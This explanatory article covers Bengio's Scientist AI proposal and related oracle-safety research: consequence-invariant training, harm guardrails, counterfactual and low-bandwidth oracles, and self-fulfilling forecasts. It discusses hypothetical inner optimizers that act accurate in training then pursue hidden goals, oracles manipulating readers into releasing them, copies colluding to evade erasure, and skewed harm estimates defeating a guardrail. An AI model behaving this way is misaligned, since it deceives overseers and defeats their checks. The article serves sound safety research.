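# Can AI predictors and oracles stay free of goals? The debate over Bengio's Scientist AI

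## What Scientist AI is, and what "non-agentic" means

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, leads the work at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded for the purpose. The proposal assumes that a machine can understand the world, including the people and machines in it that pursue goals, without preferring any outcome to any other, which critics dispute. A weather model, for example, forecasts a hurricane but has no preference about where it makes landfall. In a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) made the same comparison with the laws of physics, which have no preference for any state of the world, and argued that a very good simulator of them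 would be trustworthy for that reason.

Few people would dispute that the weather model is indifferent. Unlike that model, Scientist AI would have to model people and would learn largely from their writing. It would also give answers that people then act on. The dispute is over whether such a system would still be indifferent.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) argues that the leading companies' push toward general-purpose AI agents could end in an irreversible loss of human control. It traces the danger to the usual training methods. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for results, and imitation of human text can pass on human drives such as self-preservation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show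 in the system's answers. Bengio and his co-authors wanted a system without this goal-seeking for scientific research and for checking the actions of less trustworthy AI. They also wanted it to eventually help build superintelligent AI, which they consider particularly dangerous to attempt with agents.

LawZero started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the governments of Canada and Germany have since contributed CAN$300 million. Scientist AI was still under development in July 2026, when LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale.

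### Predictors, oracles and agents

A predictor is a system that outputs probabilities, either for statements ("it will rain in Montreal on January 1st") or for the next piece of a text. Large language models start as text predictors, and developers then tune them to follow instructions. An oracle is an AI that its operators allow only to answer questions. A system is an agent if training or a search at run time has selected its outputs because of the outcomes they bring about. A chess program is an agent within the game because it picks moves that lead to a win.

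A system is an oracle because of what its operators permit it to do and an agent because of how its outputs came about, so it can be both if it picks its answers for their effect on the listener. When LawZero calls Scientist AI non-agentic, it means that nothing has picked the answers for that effect.

LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI: Safe by Design, by Not Desiring* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026), divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. For example, a scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send email and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. The design limits affordances and goal-directedness but not intelligence.

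Goal-directedness is the hardest of these to define, and the overview explains it with an example. On this account, a program that sorts pictures into two classes has no preference if its developers train it only to give accurate probabilities, because the data alone determine what it should output. If the developers count errors on one class double, they add a preference that did not come from the data. A language model that has only learned the statistics of human text likewise has no preference. It can still produce goal-directed behavior if a prompt sets up a character with a goal and the model continues the text as such a person would.

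A dangerous agent needs all three components, and in the 2025 paper Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one of them would deal with most of the risk of losing control. They still limit two, affordances and goals, because agency comes in degrees and safety engineering calls for redundancy. The two limits are not equally strong. The predictor's affordances are limited because it can output only a probability, which has only one correct value. But the same paper grants that even an AI sealed inside an isolated computer has some affordances, because it can affect the people who operate it. People might, for example, reorganize a hospital because of a predictor's output. The more they rely on the predictor, the more the safety case depends on the absence of goals.

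Bengio's talk proposes a way to measure how agentic an AI is. An AI is agentic to the degree that it brings things about robustly, despite chance and even opponents, and its score is the number of bits needed to specify actions that succeed. In the board game Go, for example, if about one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn and a game takes about a hundred moves, random play wins with a probability of 0.01^100, or 10^-200, which corresponds to roughly 664 bits. The laws of physics score zero. A Go program with a high score is harmless because its goal concerns only the game. Bengio worries about a high score combined with a bad goal in the wider world. On this measure, "non-agentic" means a score near zero.

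### The design in mid-2026

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed description of Scientist AI, in three stages. To follow one sentence through these stages, suppose a manufacturer writes in a press release, "Our home battery is safe."

The first stage rewrites the sources. Software turns the sentence into a record of the form "The manufacturer stated in a press release of March 2026: our home battery is safe." That record is true whether or not the battery is safe. Bengio and colleagues call this procedure epistemic contextualization. It puts every statement into one of two grammatical forms. Direct measurements, computation results and proven statements appear as plain facts. Everything else appears as something somebody said, with the source, place and date, and Bengio would treat even the claims in a scientific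 paper this way. To illustrate the purpose, Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet that fills up with text saying the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to say so too, while a model trained on the rewritten records would learn more about the people who say it.

In the second stage, a neural network learns to assign probabilities to statements. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a set of starting beliefs on the data. This is written P(y | x, D), where D is the collection of rewritten records, x is the context of a question and y is the statement. The starting beliefs are meant to be broad and to favor short explanations. Nobody can compute the exact posterior over everything expressible in language, so the network approximates it.

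The plain sentence "the battery is safe" now comes back, as one possible explanation of why the manufacturer wrote what it wrote. The design obliges the system to include it among the explanations, next to others such as "the manufacturer wants to sell batteries". Some invented numbers show what this does. Say that nine in ten batteries of this type are safe, that makers of safe batteries publish such a sentence 95% of the time, and that makers of unsafe ones do so 80% of the time. The posterior probability that the battery is safe is then

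0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.91.

The press release moves the estimate by about one percentage point, because companies write such things whether or not the battery is safe. If a fire test then gives instrument readings that would occur 5% of the time with a safe battery and 60% of the time with an unsafe one, the probability that the battery is safe falls to 47%. The model never has to produce what a company, or anybody else, would write next.

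For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, much as a proof sketch helps a mathematician judge a conjecture. The predictor assigns a probability to each and averages over them. LawZero's names for the parts have changed. The 2025 paper had a "world model" that generated theories and an "inference machine" that used them to answer questions, while the March 2026 overview has a "generator" and an "estimator". According to the overview, the generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments without much harm, as long as the estimator that judges them is neutral. Safety therefore depends almost entirely on the estimator, which the later paper calls the predictor.

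Most of the safety argument depends on a further condition for the second stage, which is that training must be consequence-invariant. This means that training never favors one candidate predictor over another because of what the predictor's answers cause once people use them. The 2026 paper calls the resulting predictor "disinterested" and, in a narrow sense, "honest": the prior, the type of model and the data determine its answers, and preferences about their effects play no part. An honest predictor in this sense can still be wrong if the data are poor or the computing power runs out. It also doesn't seek out better data. When two theories fit the past equally well, the predictor averages over both and has no drive to run the experiment that would decide between them.

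The third stage determines whether the system releases an answer. The predictor runs inside a scaffold, ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and acts on what it returns. The scaffold includes a guardrail, a check that blocks an action or an answer when its predicted probability of harm is too high. Suppose someone asks whether the battery is safe to install in a school. The guardrail estimates the probability of some specified harm twice, once assuming the system answers and once assuming it stays silent, and takes the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If answering raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the difference is about 2.3, and the system withholds the answer if that is above a threshold fixed in advance. The guardrail would presumably allow the question about the school and block one about how to make the same battery explode in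 a crowded building. For a public version, the March overview also suggests limiting users to questions about facts and barring them from asking what an agent, such as an expert chemist, would do in their place.

The guardrail gets its estimates of harm from the same predictor whose answers it checks, so if the predictor skewed those estimates, the guardrail would not catch it. The guardrail is therefore of little use unless the predictor is disinterested.

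Much of this is still only a specification. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the rewriting stage but gives no finished algorithm. It also assumes that a model will handle the factual form correctly outside science and mathematics, where it has few plain facts to learn from, and says that experiments must confirm this. The full design starts from an untrained network because an existing language model would retain what it had learned from imitating people.

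### Tool AI and the oracle in a box

The hope of building AI without goals is older than LawZero. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed a nonprofit that was trying to work out how to give a future superintelligence "friendly" goals. He argued that the Institute had neglected a safer option, "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and has no reason to trick the driver. He wrote that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains it to the user. Since programmers can write the second step either way, he saw no reason to assume that an advanced AI must be an agent.

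Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, replied that the tool sounds safe only when described in English. If the plan is a DNA sequence and an assurance that the resulting protein cures cancer, a patient can't check it the way a driver checks a route against the streets. The programmers might therefore require that the user understand the plan, but the program would then have to choose explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs, which is agency by the definition given above.

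Scientist AI avoids part of this objection because it only assigns probabilities to statements, and those probabilities do not depend on what anybody wants. Karnofsky's tool still searches for the action that maximizes something. The objection applies again as soon as someone asks the predictor for a plan. Another difference makes LawZero's task harder. Karnofsky was thinking of software in which a programmer writes each step and can leave out the one that executes the action. Nobody writes the steps inside a trained neural network, so the absence of a goal has to come from training.

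Also in 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analyzed ways of controlling an oracle in *Thinking inside the box*. They concluded that an AI confined to answering questions might be safer than an unrestricted one but would remain potentially dangerous. Karnofsky complained that they assumed from the outset that the AI in the box was an agent. LawZero makes a similar distinction. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas they would train the AI inside the box, so that it is "highly unlikely to develop preferences at all". If they are right, there would be much less to contain, but they claim only that preferences are highly unlikely, and nobody has yet run the training process at full scale.

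Goals could enter when the predictor is trained, when it is asked a question, or when its answers are used. Training that rewards only accuracy might still produce a network with its own goals, but a theorem in the 2026 paper bounds the chance of that under stated assumptions. Some answers change what they describe, as a published election forecast can, and if several answers would each come true, something has to choose among them. One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. A person or a scaffold can also ask the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, take that action, feed back the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that this could turn Scientist AI into an agent, and LawZero is researching agentic systems built on top of the predictor.

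## Training a predictor without giving it goals

During training, a predictor could pick up goals from the text it learns from or from the rule that scores its answers. People with goals wrote most of that text, and to predict it well, a system has to work out what they want and how they would try to get it.

### Learning from people's writing

A model can predict what a character with goals will do without having those goals itself. Since 2022, many alignment researchers have called a model that has learned only to predict text a "simulator", and the characters in its text "simulacra". The same model will plan a smuggler's border crossing or the smuggler's arrest, depending on how the text opens. When the scene changes, the character disappears, and the model's training doesn't reward it for preserving the character.

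Chess shows the difference between imitating an agent and being one. A network trained to predict grandmasters' moves usually chooses moves that help it win, but it also makes the mistakes a grandmaster would probably make. Reinforcement learning from wins and losses would not train a network to reproduce those mistakes.

The simulator picture is too simple in one respect, because a good predictor does more than replay the processes that produced its text. Suppose some web pages print a weakly scrambled password followed by the password itself. The people who made the pages started with the password and scrambled it. A model that reads from left to right reaches the scrambled version first, so it predicts the password better if it learns to unscramble it, which nobody in the data did.

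A more serious objection is that very capable systems may need goal-directed reasoning. To do research better than people can, a system may have to choose its steps because of where they lead and change them when something gets in the way. If so, a model that portrays a superhuman researcher must contain this kind of reasoning, however little reinforcement learning was used to train it. Defenders answer that a model can pursue a goal when the context calls for it without having the same goal in every context. Critics expect such a model to end up with a constant goal, because a system with long-term aims has a reason to remove whatever interferes with them. Scientist AI's predictor would only rate statements, so this objection applies mainly to the Explainer, which has to search for useful statements.

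Michael Cohen, a co-author of both Scientist AI papers, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind are more optimistic about imitation than LawZero is. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they argue that even a very advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had it, so a system that took control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation. They argue that even a model continuing a story about a superintelligence would write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the real world.

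One weakness of this argument is that no human has ever had enough power to rule everyone else, so the data contain no record of what people would do with it. Some would probably use it to rule. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues also warned that an AI with ordinary human instincts could be dangerous if many copies of it ran and communicated quickly. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is also narrower than what LawZero needs, because a predictor that flattered its users or skewed its estimates of harm would be useless as a guardrail even if it never killed anybody.

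### What text about AI does to a model

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training text matters. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models, each on roughly 550 billion tokens (word fragments), and varied only the text about AI. They trained the first model on ordinary web text and filtered out most discussion of AI for the second. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face high-stakes decisions. The AIs behave badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

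They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, the assistant designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the assistant's own values. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios based on articles but not those based on textbooks, so the textbook scenarios show whether an effect carries over to new situations. The table gives the share of bad choices before any further tuning.

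| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over, while the bad ones had a small effect that did not. The team then trained all four models in the same way to be chat assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose badly on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on the bad examples also chose badly less often than the ordinary one, so models don't simply copy their training text. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and they point out that two-option questions measure a model's inclinations,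 not what it would do.

Text about AI therefore changes how a model portrays an AI assistant. The test can't distinguish a model that has come to prefer power from one that has learned to predict that assistants will seize it, because both would choose the same option.

It has even less bearing on a predictor that learns from records of the form "A said X". All four models learned from text in its usual form and then answered in the role of an assistant. Scientist AI's predictor would not be asked to play a role when answering a factual question. Stories about rebellious AI might still shift its estimate of how AI systems behave.

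The predictor would also keep the ability to imitate. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues explain how to recover an ordinary language model's next-word probabilities from their predictor by asking how likely a text's continuation is to begin with a given word. Their design relies on the predictor not using this ability when it answers factual questions. They suggest training an existing language model further on the rewritten records with the new objective, then measuring whether it becomes safer and more accurate. This experiment would be more informative than the one by Tice's team.

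### A training signal that ignores consequences

Better data would not help if training then rewarded the predictor for what its answers bring about. Consequence-invariant training forbids this whenever developers choose between predictors, including when they decide which saved version to keep. Suppose a company releases two versions of a financial forecaster for a month and keeps the one whose forecasts came true more often. If forecasts of bank runs help cause them, this procedure favors a version that causes them. Bengio and colleagues would choose between versions only by their performance on a fixed dataset. The month's events could enter a later dataset as ordinary records, but they could not affect the current training run.

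The predictor can still learn about consequences under this rule. Training can penalize it for giving the wrong probability that a bank run will follow a forecast, but not for causing the bank run.

The paper also states the rule mathematically. Let σ be a relabeling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the probabilities in the starting beliefs, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin flip. Let Q be a predictor and σQ the same predictor with the labels swapped. Training is consequence-invariant if

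ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}),

where ν is the probability that training moves from one predictor to the next. A process that favored predictors for causing heads would break this equation, because it would treat the relabeled predictors differently.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time. If the predictor publishes any probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true probability. A predictor with the goal of moving the marker to +5 could forecast 75% whenever the marker was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above, and its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. A predictor that respects the mirror symmetry between left and right can't do this. If it pushes the marker right at +3, it must push it equally hard to the left at −3, but steering toward +5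 requires a push to the right at both. It could still steer toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

The paper proves that the exact posterior has this kind of symmetry. It requires the symmetry only of the training process, so the trained predictor may still make lopsided errors. The paper also concedes that the symmetry is hard to verify from a system's behavior.

People already disagreed in 2025 about whether such a rule keeps agency out. In the forum discussion of that year's paper by Bengio and colleagues, a commenter objected that the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. A network that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone treats its outputs as moves, with no change to the network.

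A respondent, who noted that the paper's arguments were Bengio's views and not the respondent's own, answered by ranking training methods from dangerous to safe. A system that takes many actions per second for years and is trained on a company's stock price is at the dangerous end. Reinforcement learning for current language models is much less dangerous, because the tasks are shorter and less connected to the outside world. At the safe end, the training signal depends on the output and not on what the output causes. The respondent thought competent training at the dangerous end would almost certainly produce a powerful agent. They thought an agent was much less likely at the safe end, though one could still arise by accident or if developers trained a model to copy an existing agent.

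The commenter agreed that agency was a spectrum and that the proposal pushed away from it, but expected the safeguards to fail with superhuman systems. For example, a model that learns to predict deceptive agents might apply what it learned to its own behavior. Another participant suggested that if less agentic training needs more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra computing power might bring back some of the agency.

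Developers often try to improve a predictor with reinforcement learning, adding a penalty for straying from what the original predictor would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio co-wrote, shows that this penalty becomes unreliable when the original is a Bayesian model of someone trustworthy, so starting with a safe predictor would not make later reinforcement learning safe.

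### The bound on dangerous predictors

The respondent's ranking gives no probabilities. Bengio and colleagues tried to supply a bound in 2026. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of some specified harm by more than a fixed limit, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem is

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both terms depend on sorting predictors into bands by their loss, the training score for how far they are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of a band.

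In an invented example, if at most one predictor in a billion (10^-9) is dangerous in any band and training raises their share 1,000-fold, the probability of ending up with a dangerous one is at most 10^-6. If training raises their share a billionfold, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

The short proof shows that, after training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be higher. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how large C_bad and R_shell are in practice.

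The paper argues that, for R_shell, serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In its hypothetical example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000.

But errors in a neural network are rarely independent. If 1% of predictors had learned that flattery is always harmless, and that belief caused all 10,000 errors, then 1% of predictors would make all of them. Bengio and colleagues use the calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They acknowledge that their case for rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where a network can vary a lot with little change in its loss.

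R_shell also has to be small where the loss is low, because the useful predictors are there. Networks with random weights almost never predict well, so the relevant share is what someone would find by drawing random weights repeatedly until a network had a low loss. In the 2025 forum discussion, a participant gave this procedure as an example of something that people would not consider safer than ordinary training.

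The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favors dangerous predictors. Training could still favor them by accident if something it responds to, such as gradient size, is associated with danger. One proposed test is to compare networks with equal loss to see whether such features predict which ones are dangerous. Nobody can compute either term directly. A search at one level of loss could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but finding none would not prove the claim.

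The paper therefore proves the inequality and the symmetry of the exact posterior, but it has to assume that:

- dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss;
- training does not enrich them much;
- the starting beliefs and the dataset are neutral, meaning that nobody has arranged them to steer the posterior toward harm;
- the exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail, even though many answers that each add a little risk could add up.

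The paper excludes honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, agents built on top of the predictor, and groups of interacting predictors. For readers who don't accept the assumption about enrichment, it offers a weaker result: with enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. This result doesn't cover the predictor that real training produces, because training stops well before that limit.

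### Hidden goals and hidden explanations

Consequence-invariance limits what training rewards, but a network may still develop computations that training did not directly reward. One example is an inner optimizer, a process within the network that pursues a goal. In the worst case, it would answer accurately during training so that training would not change it, then pursue its own goal after deployment. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019, mainly with reinforcement learning in mind.

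Cohen and Hutter consider this strategy unlikely in an imitator. It makes sense only for a process that represents itself as running on a computer on Earth, expects training to alter it and expects its later outputs to affect the world. An imitator needs none of these beliefs to predict well. During training, the process would also do nothing except approve predictions made by another part of the network. Something simpler could do the same job, so Cohen and Hutter expect training to replace the process, though they are less sure of this because it depends on the network's architecture.

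The first point is weaker for Scientist AI than for an imitator. The guardrail has to predict what would happen if the system released a given answer, so the design requires training on such questions, which would teach the network a good deal about its own effects on the world. That knowledge is not a goal, but Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on an inner process having no use for it.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter. An inner optimizer would still have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and they expect such patterns to be rare. But that assumption is weakest for an inner optimizer, because a single process with a single goal would coordinate the errors by itself.

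Detecting such a process is difficult because a network may have information that its answers don't reveal, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Scientist AI's Explainer partly addresses this, since people can read the reasons it proposes and training penalizes reasons that don't support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Explainer can't reveal anything the network represents but can't put into words.

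A predictor could also match the posterior perfectly and still go wrong if the posterior favored a strange explanation of the data. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings are producing its data and will falsify the data when it suits them. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would first have to pick our world out of all the worlds they might imitate. A hypothesis that picks out our world in the same way but leaves out the beings is simpler, so a predictor that prefers short explanations would favor it.

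Bengio and colleagues add that a posterior containing such a hidden actor would predict the harm the actor would do, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. That works only if the posterior is right about the actor's intentions. The theorem uses the posterior's own probabilities to decide which predictors are dangerous, so if the posterior missed a real threat, a harmful predictor could count as safe.

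The commenter who objected to the sharp line between agents and non-agents raised a related problem that can arise without a hidden actor. Several models of the world may fit all the data but make different predictions about what nobody has observed, and a superintelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing. The exact posterior doesn't allow this choice, because it averages over all the models. Suppose two theories explain every past record about a drug equally well and start with equal weight. One gives a 2% chance that a new combination of drugs is harmful, and the other gives 40%, so the posterior probability is 21%. A network that answered 2% would contradict no past observation. Training should still penalize it for departing from the average, and the design reserves a minimum share of the training questions for questions about harm. But nobody can calculate the exact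 average for questions about the real world, so training must use an approximation to detect the error.

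## Asking questions when the answer can change the outcome

A predictor that comes out of training without goals may still have to answer questions whose answers change what they describe. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, illustrates the problem with a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. In a version with slightly different numbers, the start-up has a 40% chance if the oracle says nothing. If the oracle announces 2%, the investors leave and the chance becomes 2%. If it announces 90%, money and good engineers arrive and the chance becomes 90%. An announcement of 80% would also come true, but if the oracle announces 79%, the investors' doubts push the chance below 79%, and if it announces 81%, their enthusiasm pushes it above 81%.

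These three answers are self-fulfilling predictions, which come true because the oracle announced them. They are also self-consistent, meaning that each is still correct after people have read it and reacted. The founder's question doesn't determine which of them the oracle should give, so the choice has to depend on something else.

Suppose the oracle goes by accuracy. Language models train on log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a self-consistent answer p, the average loss is

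−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is about 0.10 for the 2% answer, 0.50 for 80% and 0.33 for 90%. Of the three, an oracle that took its own influence into account and minimized this loss would announce 2%. It would ruin the company without saying anything false, because near-certain failure is easier to predict than probable success.

Training on old records doesn't reward a predictor for influencing outcomes, since its answers can't affect records that already exist. Consequence-invariant training extends the same protection to later choices between predictors. But Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that training on old records doesn't penalize such behavior either, so it leaves open what a model will do once its answers begin to matter. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes other ways the same behavior could arise. A model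 might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score, or companies might compete until only the forecasters with the best records remain. With a very powerful predictor, much more than one start-up would be at stake. Hubinger and colleagues note that highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

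Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from a much worse case than LawZero does. Their oracle is already an agent, has unlimited intelligence and would say whatever got it released. Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, gives it nothing to gain from its readers. Occasionally, at random, the system erases an answer before anybody reads it, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. Every other time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

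R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the outcome, S is the score, and I is 1 if the system erased the answer and 0 if it didn't. Since the oracle can earn a reward only when no reader could have reacted, its best answer is its real estimate for that situation. For the start-up, this is 40%.

The design works only if the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scoring. It also makes learning slow, because the system scores only the answers it erases, perhaps one in 1,000. If a start-up takes five years to succeed or fail, the score for a prediction about it takes five years to arrive. When an erased answer predicts whether a medical treatment works, the oracle learns something useful only if somebody then tests the treatment.

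The answer also describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the resulting error with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the system published a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. So if a company would have made 6 and the network published a forecast of 6, the company made 7.8. With training, the network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed too low. The correct published forecast for this company was 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

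Someone with an ordinary language model might try to get the same effect by asking it to predict a world in which people ignore its output. Hubinger and colleagues argue that because people rarely ignore a good predictor, the model might assign a higher probability to something strange having happened in that world, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI, and predict accordingly. A more believable premise is that people promised to let a random number generator decide whether they would look, but the model might still assign some probability to a deceptive AI having tampered with the generator. Questions about the past avoid most of this problem, because no answer can affect what has already happened, but the founder wants to know about the future.

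### Short answers and colluding copies

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers that people have judged safe, such as "yes" and "no". A one-word answer is very unlikely to persuade somebody to release the oracle, as a long answer might, or to lead people to a self-confirming outcome that nobody had imagined. *Predicting perverse donors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the second possibility for any AI that only predicts.

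The oracle's answer can still be self-fulfilling, because people read it before the system scores it. If the list were 2%, 80% and 90%, the oracle would choose 2%. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend the design for questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle answers, which rules out the founder's question.

Short lists also carry little information. Suppose people trust any five-bit message, which allows 32 answers, and their question has 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could supply the ten bits needed, five each. But if nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle could contribute half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit from its effect on the readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow several oracles only where people can score each answer before asking the next question.

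Counterfactual oracles can undermine each other without exchanging messages. Suppose two investment funds consult separate copies of the same oracle, and each copy's answers are erased at different random times. When the first copy's answer is erased, investors still read the second copy's. If that answer is 2%, the start-up will probably fail, and the first copy scores well if its own answer was also 2%. Because both copies run the same program, each can predict the other's answer. Both could therefore settle on 2%, and the erasures would no longer prevent a self-fulfilling prediction.

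A single random draw that erased every copy's answer at once would solve this, but competing companies would have to agree to share it. Hubinger and colleagues similarly think that hiding one model's output is not enough, because other predictors may anticipate that output and act on it. They propose that users ask about worlds without powerful AI, but the answers would be of little use to a founder whose investors consult a powerful AI.

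### Changing the score

Erasure discards most of the feedback, so it would be more efficient to find a scoring rule that rewards honesty even when people read every answer. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who can't influence the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is, under fairly mild conditions, almost never self-consistent, meaning that it almost never matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is made.

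In the start-up example, suppose that near 2%, each percentage point the oracle cuts from its forecast lowers the true chance by half a point. If it announces 1%, the true chance is 1.5%, and the average log loss falls from 0.098 to 0.079. The forecast is now wrong, but the outcome has become easier to predict, which more than makes up for the error. An oracle that minimized log loss would therefore announce 2% only if its answer had to be self-consistent. Without that requirement, it would give a lower forecast that was both harmful and inaccurate.

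For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to self-consistency if the forecast's influence has a known limit. The rules are impractical because they reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. Under these rules, the oracle also still prefers either the highest or the lowest self-consistent answer, which in the example means 90% or 2%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In simulations with five outcomes and random reactions, the best-scoring forecast under a standard rule missed the true probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

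The same paper describes a way to remove the preference. Developers treat people's reaction to the last forecast as fixed, fit the next forecast to it, publish that one and repeat. Under suitable conditions, the forecasts settle on a self-consistent answer, and the starting point determines which. Forecasts for the start-up would fall toward 2% if the first were 40%, and rise toward 90% if it were 85%. The procedure includes no preference for failure, yet the company that starts at 40% fails. An oracle without goals can therefore do as much damage as one that prefers predictable outcomes.

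Hudson instead considers questions that ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take. Suppose the start-up has a 60% chance of succeeding if investors fund it and a 2% chance if they don't. Because the question specifies the funding decision, neither forecast can change its own outcome by changing that decision. But a single oracle could still influence whether investors fund the start-up. It could falsely claim that the chance is only 1% even with funding. Investors then wouldn't fund it, so nobody would discover that the claim was false, and the oracle would score well for its accurate 2% forecast.

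Hudson proposes using two oracles and scoring each by the difference between its own result and the other's. A more predictable outcome improves both results equally, so neither oracle can raise its score by steering investors toward it. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the investors take the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities. The proof assumes that both oracles have access to those probabilities and that each maximizes only its own score. Two copies with a shared goal outside the score could still agree on the same false claim.

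### How Scientist AI would choose an answer

In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors planned for Scientist AI to answer counterfactual questions, as though its answers would have no effect. An early critic objected that this would make its predictions less accurate, because people ask for predictions in order to use them. Heitzig makes the same point about the founder. The answer assumes that she never learns it, so once she has read it, it describes a situation other than her own. If the oracle tells everyone the chance is 40%, the investors' doubts lower the real chance below 40%.

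In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead have the predictor treat a released answer as an intervention (a change somebody makes to the world from outside) rather than as evidence, and estimate what would follow. Someone who hears that a well-informed oracle gave a start-up 2% might infer that the oracle knew of fraud at the company. When the predictor estimates the effects of releasing "2%", it may revise its estimate of what investors will do next, but not of whether the founder has already committed fraud. To train the predictor to make this distinction, Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small situations in which a prediction affects the outcome and adding the results to the dataset.

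For every number that the system might release, there is then one correct probability of success, and the predictor has nothing to choose. The choice comes afterward, when the scaffold looks for an answer q that satisfies

q = Q(success | do(release q)),

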